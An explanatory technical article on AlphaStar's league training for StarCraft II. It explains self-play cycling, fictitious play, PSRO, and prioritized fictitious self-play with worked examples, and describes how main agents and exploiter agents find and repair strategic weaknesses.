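# Exploiter Agents and League Training in AlphaStar

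## Why self-play agents can be beaten by narrow strategies

AlphaStar is a program built by the AI laboratory DeepMind to play StarCraft II, a real-time strategy video game from Blizzard Entertainment. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster, the top league of Blizzard's online ladder. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that its rating was above those of 99.8% of ranked human players. AlphaStar's neural networks first learned to imitate recorded human games. They then improved by reinforcement learning, playing a great many games and shifting towards the actions that led to wins. In this second stage, they played against other networks from a growing pool called the league. DeepMind trained some of the networks in the league, called exploiters, solely to find ways of beating the others.

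AlphaStar's league uses exploiters to address a known weakness of self-play, in which an agent trains against current copies of itself. A self-play agent can become very strong against opponents that resemble it and still lose to a crude strategy that none of its copies used. Adding exploiters might produce an agent that is hard for anyone to exploit, or one that is hard to exploit only for the kinds of opponents the league could generate. Telling these outcomes apart takes some knowledge of the game and a little game theory.

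### A StarCraft II match

In the usual competitive format, two opponents each pick one of three races: Terran, Protoss or Zerg. The races have different units and buildings, so a plan that works for Protoss against Zerg may be useless against Terran. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, new technology or an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. A match lasts roughly ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, and both players act at the same time.

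Spending is risky from the first minute. Buying soldiers early leaves a player with fewer workers and so a smaller income later, while buying workers early leaves almost no army for a while. Players see enemy units only when their own units are close enough, so they send scouts and guess the rest of what their opponent has chosen.

A rush relies on the opponent being unprepared. In a "cannon rush", for example, a Protoss player sneaks a worker across the map and builds photon cannons, which are defensive towers, beside the enemy base. An opponent who spots this in time can destroy the cannons with workers, and the rusher will have wasted much of the early income, but an opponent who doesn't may lose within a few minutes. Such all-or-nothing openings, which players call "cheese", are mostly bad strategy because they lose to anyone who is ready for them, but they need only one unready opponent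 to succeed. Vinyals and colleagues included a cannon rush among the fixed strategies against which they tested their agents.

### Best responses and exploitability

In game theory, a strategy is a complete way of playing a game; machine-learning researchers call it a policy. A mixed strategy picks at random among several plans with fixed probabilities. Two-player StarCraft II is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's win is the other's loss. In this section, $u(\pi, \sigma)$ is the average payoff to strategy $\pi$ against strategy $\sigma$, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

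A *best response* to $\sigma$ is whichever $\pi$ makes $u(\pi, \sigma)$ largest. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so that nobody gains by changing alone. *Exploitability* measures the distance from that state. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, define it for a pair of strategies as the average payoff that best responses achieve against them. For a single strategy in a symmetric game this comes down to

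$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = \max_{\pi} u(\pi, \sigma).$$

In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, because paper beats it every time. Playing rock half the time and the other two a quarter each has an exploitability of 1/4, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. Playing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero.

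Exploitability measures how an agent does against the opponent best able to beat it. An agent could win 99% of its ladder games and still be close to maximally exploitable, if some plan beats it every time and few ladder players know that plan. Nobody can compute exploitability for StarCraft II, because it is a maximum over every possible strategy. Training or discovering an opponent that beats the agent gives a lower bound on exploitability, but failing to find one proves little.

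A game is non-transitive if A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, use a strict version of transitivity: every agent has a rating $f$, and the result of a match between $v$ and $w$ is $f(v) - f(w)$. Training against any opponent then pushes an agent towards a higher rating. In a purely cyclic game, an agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game between agents such as neural networks is a sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. StarCraft is one of their examples of a game where cycles arise, because players act simultaneously and with hidden information. Roughly, quick and accurate control of units belongs to the transitive part and the choice of plan to the cyclic part.

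### Cycling and forgetting

Self-play works very well in transitive games. An agent learns almost nothing from playing a far weaker opponent, because it wins whatever it does, but a copy of itself is always about equally strong. Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess and Go. However, it relies on the assumption that a version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions.

Rock-paper-scissors violates the assumption completely. If the agent plays rock and each new version learns the best response to the last, the versions play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Every version beats the one before it in every game, so a training log would show unbroken improvement, while the exploitability of each version stays at 1. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post that announced the Grandmaster result, uses this example and describes the agent as "chasing its tail".

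Cycling comes from the game itself and would trap even a perfect learner, but neural networks also forget. A network stores all its skills in one set of parameters, and training adjusts those parameters only for the situations that come up. Suppose an early version of an agent can hold off a cannon rush. Later versions stop rushing because rushing no longer wins, so the defence gets no practice and may be lost after enough updates. A cannon rush would then work again, but no copy of the agent is trying one. DeepMind describes a related spiral in which some strategies are easier to improve than others, so learning concentrates on those, and the neglected strategies look weaker and weaker because the agent has abandoned them. A human who uses a neglected strategy may not need to be especially good at it to win.

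### Fictitious play and its guarantee

In 1951 the mathematician George Brown proposed a remedy he called fictitious play, in which a player responds to the opponent's whole record of moves instead of only the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that plays against itself has one record for both sides. Suppose it opens with rock and, whenever two replies are equally good, switches away from the throw it just made.

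| Throws so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best reply to the record | Exploitability of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | paper | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | paper | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | paper or scissors | 1/3 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | scissors or rock | 1/6 |
| 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 | paper or scissors | 1/12 |
| 300 | 100 | 101 | 99 | paper or scissors | 1/300 |

The agent still cycles from rock to paper to scissors, but the proportions in its record approach one third each. Other rules for ties give longer runs and slower progress towards the same limit. Only the average converges, and individual throws remain predictable. Throw 301 is certain to be scissors, so an opponent who knew that would win with rock. The guarantee therefore covers a player who draws at random from the whole record, but not the newest best response on its own, which can be as exploitable as ever.

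Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015) explain in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* that the average strategies in fictitious play converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and a few other classes of games. Brown's original process assumes an exact best response at every step and weights all past steps equally. A later generalisation allows approximate best responses if their error shrinks to zero over time. It also allows other weightings if the weight of the newest step shrinks to zero slowly enough that the sum of these weights over all steps is infinite.

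Those conditions are easier to meet than they sound, because the average changes only a little each time. Suppose a reply earns $\epsilon$ less than the best reply, and the newest strategy then enters the average with weight $\alpha$. Heinrich and colleagues show that, against the new average, the old reply earns at most $\epsilon + \alpha(R - \epsilon)$ less than the best reply, where $R$ is the range of payoffs. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $R = 2$, that bound is 0.119, so a learner that starts from its previous reply needs only a small improvement at each step.

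They used this to build fictitious self-play (FSP), in which reinforcement learning supplies the approximate best responses and a second learner represents the average by imitating the agent's own past play. Heinrich and Silver then used neural networks for both roles and tested them on Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game small enough to measure exploitability exactly. Exploitability fell to 0.06, while standard reinforcement learning methods diverged. Their method also diverged when they replaced the memory of the agent's whole past behaviour with a window of recent behaviour, which is fairly direct evidence that the long memory prevented divergence. Many later systems skip the second learner. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how they save past versions of the agent and draw opponents from them with equal probability. AlphaStar's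 designers built on this form of FSP.

### Policy Space Response Oracles

Saving old versions and training against them is one case of a broader scheme. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call the scheme Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), an "oracle" being any procedure that returns a best response. It runs as follows:

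1. Start with a population of one policy, which acts at random.
2. Play the policies in the population against each other and record the average results in a payoff matrix.
3. Compute from the matrix a probability for each policy.
4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
5. Add the new policy to the population and return to step 2.

The outcome depends on the probabilities chosen in step 3. If the newest saved policy gets all the probability, the scheme repeats the endless cycle above. Equal probabilities give fictitious play. If the probabilities are the Nash equilibrium of the payoff matrix, the scheme becomes an older algorithm called double oracle. Zhang and colleagues trace double oracle through rock-paper-scissors. The population starts with rock and adds paper. The equilibrium of those two is pure paper, so the algorithm adds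 the best response to paper, which is scissors. With all three present, the equilibrium is one third each. Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in two-player games that can be written as a finite table, but in the worst case it must first add every strategy in the game, as it did in rock-paper-scissors.

Lanctot and colleagues saw drawbacks in both fictitious play and double oracle. Fictitious play ignores how good the past policies are. Double oracle trains only against opponents that the equilibrium uses, so its policies may be helpless against any others. As a compromise, they gave every policy in the population a minimum probability. In Leduc poker, a six-card game, their agents' exploitability fell faster at first than that of neural fictitious self-play but levelled off at a higher value. Their agents were therefore more vulnerable to a worst-case opponent, even though they won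 more against a set of fixed opponents.

They also measured how much ordinary independent learners overfit to their training partners. In a simple laser-tag game, they paired agents from separate training runs that differed only in the random seed. Compared with agents trained together, these pairs earned 34% less combined reward on the smallest map and 72% less on the largest. Training against a population reduced those drops to 5.5% and 15%. Combined reward does not show who would win, so these results show overfitting rather than defeat, but an agent so closely fitted to one partner could plausibly lose to an unfamiliar opponent.

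Vinyals and colleagues describe their league as related to PSRO but different in that it gives agents particular targets for their approximate best responses. The main agents, which are meant to beat everyone, play past players at a frequency that depends on the win rate against each. The exploiters target the weaknesses of the main agents or of the league as a whole.

### Where StarCraft II breaks the assumptions

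StarCraft II between two players is zero-sum, as the convergence theorem requires, but the theorem also requires the error in the agent's best responses to shrink to zero. At each step AlphaStar has about $10^{26}$ possible actions, and it learns whether it has won only after thousands of them. Reinforcement learning in such a space finds improvements close to what the agent already does. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to build and manoeuvre ground units. If it builds aircraft and flies them clumsily, it loses more, so learning pushes it back to ground units, even if skilful use of aircraft would beat everything it currently meets. It is extremely unlikely to stumble on the whole sequence, from the right buildings to competent flying. The error in the best responses therefore need not shrink to zero, however long training runs, so the theorem does not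 guarantee convergence.

DeepMind concluded that even a league with exploiters would have almost no chance of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge. Every agent in the league therefore started from a network trained on human replays, and rewards and penalties kept it close to human play. Human data greatly widens the search, and it also means that the league's strategies developed from what ladder players already did.

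A league's payoff matrix omits any strategy that no agent has found, so the league can look unexploitable when it isn't. Suppose a league has discovered rock and paper but never scissors. Paper beats rock, so the league's equilibrium is pure paper, which no member can exploit. Its exploitability is 0 within the league but 1 in the full game, where scissors beats it. Rock looks worthless in this league, although it is the only throw that beats scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues argue more generally that an agent that looks dominated may belong to a cycle nobody has fully observed yet, and that a finite population supports no strong conclusion about strategies outside it without further assumptions about the game.

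Under plain fictitious self-play (FSP), an agent can fail to learn to counter a strategy even when the league contains it. DeepMind found plain FSP insufficient to produce strong agents. AlphaStar's league eventually held almost 900 saved players. If an agent always lost to one of them and always beat the rest, its average win rate under equal sampling would still be 99.9%, and fixing the weakness would raise it by only about 0.1 percentage points.

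## Prioritized fictitious self-play: choosing opponents by win rate

Plain fictitious self-play (FSP) samples opponents equally. Vinyals and colleagues argued that this wastes many games on opponents the agent already defeats almost every time. For AlphaStar, they replaced it with prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), which gives an agent more games against the players that beat it.

Suppose agent $A$ is learning, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of frozen players it could meet, often every player saved so far. PFSP picks player $B$ with probability

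$$\frac{f(P[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}} f(P[A \text{ beats } C])}.$$

Here $P[A \text{ beats } B]$ is $A$'s current win rate against $B$, and $f$ is a function that turns a win rate into a non-negative weight. Dividing by the total weight of all candidates makes the probabilities add up to one. A constant $f$ gives every player the same chance of being chosen, as in FSP.

### The two weightings

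AlphaStar's default weighting is

$$f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1 - x)^p,$$

where $x$ is the win rate and $p$ is a positive number. Leaving draws aside, $1 - x$ is the agent's loss rate, so an opponent's weight grows with how often the agent loses to it. The exponent $p$ sets how strongly the rule favours difficult opponents. With $p$ close to zero, nearly all opponents are equally likely, and with a large $p$ the agent plays almost nobody except the opponent it does worst against. An opponent that the agent always beats has a weight of zero and gets no games.

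This can send an agent to opponents that are too strong to learn from. An agent that loses every game, whatever it tries, gets very little information about which of its actions to change. PFSP therefore has a second weighting,

$$f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1 - x),$$

which is the variance of a game's result if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. It is largest at a win rate of 50% and falls to zero at both ends, so the agent mostly plays opponents near its own level. Vinyals and colleagues used it for main exploiters, which start again from the supervised agent after each reset and are at first much weaker than the main agents they have to beat. They also used it for main agents that were struggling.

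For an agent that beats four saved players 95%, 70%, 40% and 10% of the time, the rules divide its games like this:

| Rule | Beaten 95% of the time | Beaten 70% | Beaten 40% | Beaten 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSP | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| $f_{\text{hard}}$, $p = 1$ | 3% | 16% | 32% | 49% |
| $f_{\text{hard}}$, $p = 2$ | 0.2% | 7% | 29% | 64% |
| $f_{\text{hard}}$, $p = 10$ | 0% | 0% | 2% | 98% |
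| $f_{\text{var}}$ | 8% | 36% | 41% | 15% |

In the $p = 2$ row, for instance, the four weights are 0.0025, 0.09, 0.36 and 0.81. They add up to 1.2625, and 0.81 divided by 1.2625 is 64%.

### What the weighting does for a rare exploiter

Suppose a league has 100 saved players, and the agent beats 99 of them 95% of the time but beats the last, an exploiter, only 10% of the time. FSP gives the exploiter 1% of the agent's games. With $f_{\text{hard}}$ and $p = 2$, the 99 ordinary players have a combined weight of 99 × 0.0025 = 0.2475 and the exploiter has a weight of 0.81, so it gets about 77% of the games.

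The emphasis on the exploiter fades automatically as the agent learns to beat it. When the agent wins half its games against the exploiter, the exploiter gets about 50% of the agent's matches. At a 70% win rate the share is 27%, and at 95% it is 1%, the same as for each of the other 99 players.

These figures depend heavily on $p$ and the size of the league. With $p = 1$, the exploiter's initial share is 15% instead of 77%. In a larger league, the many small weights of the other players add up. If the agent beats 899 players 95% of the time and one exploiter 10% of the time, $f_{\text{hard}}$ with $p = 2$ gives the exploiter 26% of the games, compared with 0.1% under FSP.

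PFSP can also concentrate on an opponent for too long. If the agent cannot find a counter to the exploiter, $f_{\text{hard}}$ keeps matching the two, and the agent keeps losing nine games in ten. Switching to $f_{\text{var}}$ avoids this, but in the 100-player league it cuts the exploiter's share of games to 1.9%, hardly better than FSP. An agent that needs the easier curriculum therefore gets little practice against the exploit until it switches back.

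In both versions, the main agent plays against exploiters only as frozen copies. A weakness found by an exploiter doesn't affect PFSP's choices until a saved player exploits it.

### The max-min reading

Vinyals and colleagues interpret $f_{\text{hard}}$ as a smooth approximation of max-min optimisation. FSP trains an agent to maximise its average win rate over the league, which they call max-avg, whereas max-min optimisation maximises its lowest win rate. The max-min objective is closer to minimising exploitability, which also depends only on the worst result. In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy that maximises its worst result over all possible opponents is an equilibrium strategy.

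A short calculation shows in what sense the approximation holds. Write $x_B$ for the agent's win rate against player $B$. Training against $B$ pushes the agent's parameters in the direction that raises $x_B$, which is the gradient $\nabla x_B$. Under $f_{\text{hard}}$ the average push is therefore proportional to

$$\sum_{B} (1 - x_B)^p \, \nabla x_B,$$

and this is exactly the direction that reduces

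$$\sum_{B} (1 - x_B)^{p+1}$$

fastest. With $p = 0$ the agent minimises the sum of its loss rates, which is the same as maximising its average win rate. With $p = 2$ it minimises the sum of their cubes, so one large loss rate costs more than several small ones. As $p$ grows, the largest loss rate dominates the sum and the objective approaches max-min. The calculation assumes that the candidates stay fixed, that the win rates are accurate and that reinforcement learning follows the gradient, none of which quite holds in the league.

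Vinyals and colleagues do not prove that PFSP converges. The theorem behind fictitious play applies to a learner that responds to the average of past play. PFSP deliberately departs from that average, and its opponent mixture changes whenever the agent's win rates change. Vinyals and colleagues instead justify the rule with the max-min argument and with experiments in which PFSP did better than FSP.

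A more serious limit is that the minimum covers only the players in the league. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors league holds 99 players that always throw rock, one that always throws scissors and none that throws paper. The agent may throw anything. The table gives the mixture that each rule leads to and the resulting win rates, counting a draw as half a win.

| Rule | Agent's mixture | Against the rock players | Against the scissors player | Against an outsider who always throws paper |
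|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSP | all paper | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| $f_{\text{hard}}$, $p = 2$ | 22% rock, 78% paper | 89% | 22% | 39% |
| $f_{\text{hard}}$, $p = 10$ | 58% rock, 42% paper | 71% | 58% | 21% |
| Exact max-min | 67% rock, 33% paper | 67% | 67% | 17% |

FSP ignores the scissors player. PFSP with $p = 2$ does somewhat better, but it stays well short of max-min because the 99 copies of rock still affect the sum. Focusing more sharply on hard opponents raises the agent's worst result inside the league from 0% to 67%, but lowers its result against the missing paper player from 50% to 17%. The exact max-min agent wins or draws most of its games against every opponent it has met, but still loses most of its games against paper, which it hasn't met.

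In rock-paper-scissors, the gap would soon close because the agent's own saved copies throw paper and would join the league. In StarCraft II, saved copies may not fill such gaps. PFSP can make an agent train more against an exploit once a player in the league uses it, but it does not find exploits.

*Uses in AlphaStar*, an undated page of personal notes, relays a related criticism that PFSP contracts the space of agents when it should expand it. The report is second-hand and therefore weak evidence, but the criticism is reasonable. An agent that keeps practising against opponents that beat it learns to counter known strategies, but PFSP doesn't particularly encourage it to develop new ones. AlphaStar relied mainly on the exploiters and human data for that.

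### Where the win rates come from

PFSP has to estimate every win rate it uses. The win rate between two frozen players never changes, so enough games will give an accurate estimate, but estimates of a learning agent's win rates go out of date each time its network changes. AlphaStar had 12 learning agents and, by the end, almost 900 saved players, so it had more than 10,000 changing win rates to estimate.

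A central program, the coordinator, kept an estimate of the payoff matrix and chose an opponent whenever an agent needed a new match. Other programs, called evaluators, supplemented the estimates so that each agent had up-to-date results against the whole league.

The evaluators matter because $f_{\text{hard}}$ produces little data about easy opponents. Each learning agent ran 16,000 matches at once. Suppose an agent chose all of them by $f_{\text{hard}}$ with $p = 2$, in a league where it beat 899 players 99% of the time and one exploiter 10% of the time. About 14,400 of the matches would be against the exploiter, and fewer than two would be against each of the other players. If the agent's estimated win rate against a player were 100%, it would have no matches against that player. If it then forgot how to beat that player, it would not play that player in PFSP again unless an outside check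 lowered the estimate.

DI-engine, an open-source reinforcement learning library, includes an implementation of league training. Its *Source code for ding.league.shared_payoff* keeps a running count of wins, draws and losses for each pair of players. Before adding a new result, it multiplies the old counts by a decay factor, so recent games weigh more. With a factor of 0.99, for example, the counts for a pair never add up to more than 100 games, and a result loses half its weight after 69 more games between the same pair. A draw counts as half a win.

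A pair's record decays only when the pair plays more games. If they stop playing, the record stays the same however much the learning agent changes, so the decay does nothing to solve the forgetting problem.

By default, the code assumes a win rate of 50% for any pair with fewer than eight recorded games. As a useful side effect, a newly saved exploiter in the 100-player example would start with a weight of 0.25 and immediately get about half the agent's games, before anyone knew how strong it was. A harmless new player would get the same share, but only until eight games had been recorded.

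Small samples also make the priorities less accurate. An agent that beats an opponent 95% of the time has about a 40% chance of losing at least once in ten games, and a single loss raises that opponent's weight from 0.0025 to 0.01. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the weight is nearly three times what the true win rate would give. If every estimate in the 100-player league came from only ten games, the exploiter's expected share would drop from 77% to a little over half.

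### Gaps in the published rule

The published description leaves several settings for implementers to choose. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player* has a class for each of the three kinds of agent in AlphaStar's league, with comments that closely follow the paper's wording. Its developers' choices show where the description is incomplete or causes trouble if read literally, but DeepMind may have chosen differently.

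The exponent $p$ is the most consequential gap. In the Methods section, Vinyals and colleagues allow any positive $p$. In the main text, they say PFSP adapts the probabilities "proportionally" to each opponent's win rate against the agent, which corresponds to $p = 1$. *ding.league.algorithm*, the DI-engine module that computes the probabilities, implements only $(1 - x)^2$ and $x(1 - x)$. Main agents and league exploiters both use $(1 - x)^2$ when they play the whole league. In the 100-player example, choosing between $p = 1$ and $p = 2$ makes the difference between 15% and 77% of games.

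The paper and DI-engine also differ in when they switch to $f_{\text{var}}$. Vinyals and colleagues do not define a "struggling" main agent. In DI-engine, a main agent that is due to play a current main agent it beats in 30% of games or fewer instead plays frozen copies of that opponent, chosen by $f_{\text{var}}$. For main exploiters, the paper's threshold is a 20% win rate against the current main agents. Below it, the exploiter plays half its games against the main agents' older copies and the rest against the current ones. In DI-engine, the threshold is configurable, and an exploiter below it plays only older copies of the main agent it drew. These are easier opponents, but the exploiter gets no practice against the current version until its estimated win rate passes the threshold.

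AlphaStar also reserved a small share of each main agent's games for past main exploiters and "forgotten" players, which are older main agents that the agent can no longer beat. DI-engine checks the exploiters first and matches the agent against them if its win rate against any of them is below 30%. Otherwise, it looks for an older main agent that the agent beats less than 70% of the time. A programmer questions the 30% figure in a code comment.

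The 70% test can wrongly treat a very recent copy of an agent as "forgotten", because an agent wins only slightly more than half its games against a copy of itself saved a short while ago. The code contains a function that would deal with this by ignoring the newest copies if the win rate only falls from one to the next, as it normally does. The developers left the function switched off and questioned in a note whether the players arrive in the right order.

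Both versions are also undefined when an agent's estimated win rate is 100% against every candidate, because all the weights are then zero and the formula divides zero by zero. DI-engine samples the candidates equally if the agent has lost every game, but its code has no such fallback for an agent that has won every game.

The paper and DI-engine also add players to the league at different times, which affects the candidates available to PFSP. In the paper, main agents add a frozen copy of themselves every 2 billion training steps. In DI-engine's *ding.league.player 源代码*, an agent can add one after half the maximum interval if it beats every relevant opponent more than 70% of the time. This applies to main agents too, although the code comments describe a fixed interval for them. A main agent that wins this often could therefore add copies up to twice as fast as in the paper.

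## The three kinds of agent in the AlphaStar league

PFSP picks opponents from the players in the league, so its results depend on which agents supply those players. DeepMind built two main versions of the league. The first produced the agents that beat two professional players in December 2018, and the second produced the agents that reached Grandmaster. Only the second had main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters, but the first already had agents that trained to beat a particular rival.

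### The league of January 2019

DeepMind announced the first league in January 2019. Its agents, which DeepMind called competitors, played only Protoss against Protoss, on one map. They started from a network trained to imitate human games. The league ran for 14 days and used 16 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) per agent.

The league grew by freezing an existing competitor and starting a new one from a copy of its network. Some new competitors only refined their parent's strategy, but others developed new build orders and armies. Early competitors favoured cannon rushes and fast attacks with Dark Templar, a Protoss unit that opponents cannot see without detectors. Later competitors abandoned these risky strategies. Some built extra workers to raise their income, and some sacrificed two flying units called Oracles to disrupt the enemy's workers.

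Each competitor had its own objective, which could change during training. For example, one might have to beat a single rival, and another might have to beat a range of rivals while building more of a particular unit.

*Multi-agent reinforcement learning with matchmaking policies* (Silver, Vinyals and Jaderberg, 2020), a DeepMind patent application, describes a general version of this scheme. Each learning agent has its own rule for drawing opponents and its own reward settings. After a set number of training rounds, or once the agent plays well enough, the system saves a fixed copy of it. The agent can then continue training from the network of another member of the pool, with new rewards and new opponents. In one example, an agent that needs to improve its defence plays only against agents that take quick, surprising risks. The application claims priority from the day of the January announcement,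 but DeepMind filed the full text a year later, so some of its details may come from the second league.

At the end of the 14 days, DeepMind computed the league's Nash distribution and drew agents from it without replacement, so a human opponent faced a new network in each game. Random selection protects agents that are weak on their own, just as a rock-paper-scissors player is safe only when mixing the three moves at random. The protection fails if the opponent can recognise the agent early in the game, or if the league has missed an important strategy.

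### What changed for the Grandmaster league

For the second league, DeepMind trained agents for all three races, gave them a camera view like a human player's, and set stricter limits on how often they could act. Training became fully automated and started only from networks that had learned from human games, rather than from agents from earlier experiments.

The final product was now one network per race. DeepMind could no longer hide an individual agent's flaws by sampling from a mixture of agents, so each network had to be hard to exploit by itself. A single network can still vary its play, because it samples its actions from a probability distribution, but all its strategies share the same parameters and can share the same weaknesses.

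DeepMind explained the new design by comparing it with how people practise. Someone who wants to improve at StarCraft may ask friends to play particular strategies against them. The friends help by exposing the player's flaws, without trying to become the best in the world themselves. In the first league, any competitor could have an objective of this kind. The second league permanently assigned one to 9 of its 12 learning agents.

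According to Vinyals and colleagues, the three kinds of agent differ only in which opponents they train against, when the system saves a copy of them, and how likely they are to reset to the supervised agent afterwards.

| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 (one per race) | 3 (one per race) | 6 (two per race) |
| Opponents | 35% self-play, 50% PFSP against all saved players, 15% PFSP against forgotten main players and past main exploiters | Current main agents, plus their older copies while it wins less than 20% of its games | All saved players, by PFSP |
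| Copy saved | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Reset after saving | Never | Always | 25% of the time |

A step is one cycle in which the agent observes the game and acts. DI-engine uses the same proportions, step limits and reset probabilities by default.

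**Main agents** are the agents that DeepMind wanted to keep. In self-play, the latest main agents of all three races play one another, so the Protoss main agent may meet the Terran or Zerg one as well as itself. PFSP adds games against the league's saved players.

The remaining 15% of a main agent's games are against old copies of main agents that it has forgotten how to beat and past main exploiters that still beat it. If there are no such opponents, these games become self-play, which then makes up half of the total. Main agents never reset, so each is a single network that trains for the whole run and has to retain every defence it learns.

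**Main exploiters** look for flaws in the main agents as they currently play. To meet the 70% condition, an exploiter must reach that win rate against each of the three main agents. A Terran exploiter that wins 95% of its games against the Zerg main agent but only 40% against the other two continues training until it also learns to beat them or reaches 4 billion steps. The condition therefore favors exploits that work against every race, although the step limit lets narrower ones into the league too.

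An exploiter that meets the condition also puts a lower bound on a main agent's exploitability. Ignoring draws, if a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, a 70% win rate averages 0.4 per game, so the main agent's exploitability was at least 0.4 at the time of those games.

**League exploiters** look for what Vinyals and colleagues call "global blind spots", strategies that no player in the league can beat. A main exploiter could miss such a strategy because it focuses on beating the current main agents, while a league exploiter plays against the whole league, including saved exploiters.

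The league exploiter's 70% condition becomes harder to meet as the league grows, because one bad match-up among hundreds is enough to fail it. In a large league, most league exploiters would presumably reach the limit of 2 billion steps before meeting it.

A league exploiter has a 25% chance of resetting each time it is saved, so it is saved four times between resets on average. If every save comes at the step limit, it trains for an average of 8 billion steps before it starts again, twice as long as a main exploiter can. About 6% of league exploiters would go through ten saves without a reset. The longer training gives them time to develop strategies that take too long for a main exploiter, but resetting less often probably produces less variety per unit of computation.

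Main agents can face past main exploiters both in the 50% share of ordinary PFSP games and in the reserved 15%, but they can face past league exploiters only in the 50% share. A main agent therefore gets more practice against a main exploiter than against a league exploiter that exposes equally serious flaws.

### From the supervised agent to a successful exploit

Suppose the league has been running for three weeks, and a Protoss main exploiter has just reset to the supervised Protoss agent, which was rated 3,607 MMR. The exploiter loses nearly every game against the current main agents. Suppose also that the main agents have gradually stopped guarding against cannon rushes because no opponent has used one for some time.

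The exploiter wins less than 20% of its games, so it plays half of them against older copies of the main agents, chosen with the $f_{\text{var}}$ weighting. This table uses only four copies to show how the opponents change as the exploiter improves.

| Copy of a main agent | Exploiter's win rate at first | Share of curriculum games | Win rate later | Share of curriculum games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
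| Day 1 | 50% | 56% | 95% | 8% |
| Day 5 | 20% | 36% | 70% | 37% |
| Day 12 | 3% | 6% | 30% | 37% |
| Day 20 | 1% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

At first, the exploiter mostly plays copies from the first few days of training, which it beats often enough to learn which actions help. As it improves, it plays newer copies more often. The curriculum only selects opponents against whom a better strategy wins more games, so the exploiter has to find that strategy through play.

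The exploiter copied many openings from human games, including a cannon rush. The rush beats the current main agents more often than any other strategy it has learned, so reinforcement learning makes the exploiter use the rush more often and execute it better. Once the exploiter wins more than 20% of its games, it plays only the current main agents. These agents continue to learn from their own matches, so a flaw may disappear before the exploiter has learned to use it well.

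However, a main agent doesn't appear to learn from the games in which an exploiter attacks it. A developer rebuilding the league describes each match as having a "student" and a "teacher" in the forum post *Setting `policies_to_train` on a per-episode granularity*. The post is a secondary source, and its writer had to reconcile differences between the published paper and DeepMind's pseudocode. Its description still fits the proportions of opponents that Vinyals and colleagues give for main agents, which include past exploiters but no current ones. In the more general scheme of Silver and colleagues, both sides of a match may learn from it.

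This separation gives the exploiter time to refine its strategy. If the main agent learned from every cannon rush, it might adapt while the exploiter was still clumsy, and no strong version of the rush would enter the league. However, an exploiter can win by using a flaw in the main agent's play for as long as 4 billion steps before the main agent practises against that strategy.

AlphaStar waited 370 milliseconds on average between observations, so a ten-minute match took about 1,600 steps. The limit of 4 billion steps amounts to roughly 2.5 million matches. Each agent's learner processed 50,000 steps per second, so it would reach the limit in about 22 hours. In that time, each main agent would add two new copies of itself to the league.

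When the exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, the system saves its network as a player in the league and resets it to the supervised agent. An exploiter that reaches 4 billion steps without succeeding also joins the league and resets. Adding a weak exploiter does little harm because $f_{\text{hard}}$ gives it almost no games.

### How the main agent recovers

The main agents now start to meet the cannon rusher as a saved player. Suppose the league has 500 players, 61 of them past main exploiters including the rusher, and the Protoss main agent beats the rusher in 25% of games and every other player in 95%. If the weighting is $f_{\text{hard}}$ with $p = 2$, the rusher gets 31% of the ordinary PFSP games. Those games are half of the agent's matches, so this comes to 15.5% of the total. The rusher also gets 79% of the reserved games, which are 15% of the agent's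 matches, adding about 12%. In all, it gets about 27% of the agent's matches, or more than 4,000 of the 16,000 running at any moment. If the ordinary PFSP games sampled the league equally, they would give the rusher 0.1% of the agent's matches instead of 15.5%.

The main agent could recover by scouting earlier, pulling workers off the mines to attack the cannons, or changing its opening to have soldiers in time. Any of these raises its win rate against the rusher, which reduces the rusher's share of its games. If the reserved games stop at a 30% win rate, as in DI-engine, the rusher gets about 8% of the main agent's matches when the main agent beats it 50% of the time, and about 3% at 70%.

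Beating the saved rusher is easier than learning to stop cannon rushes in general. The saved network never changes, so its cannons may tend to appear in the same places at similar times, and the main agent could learn to recognise those patterns. Lanctot and colleagues found this kind of overfitting to training partners in their laser-tag game.

Resetting the exploiter partly tests whether the main agent's defence against the cannon rush is general. The next exploiter starts from the supervised agent, which can still play the rush, and trains separately from the old rusher. If the defence works only against the old rusher's timing, the new exploiter may succeed with a slightly different rush, and this second version joins the league. If the defence is general, the new exploiter has to find another flaw.

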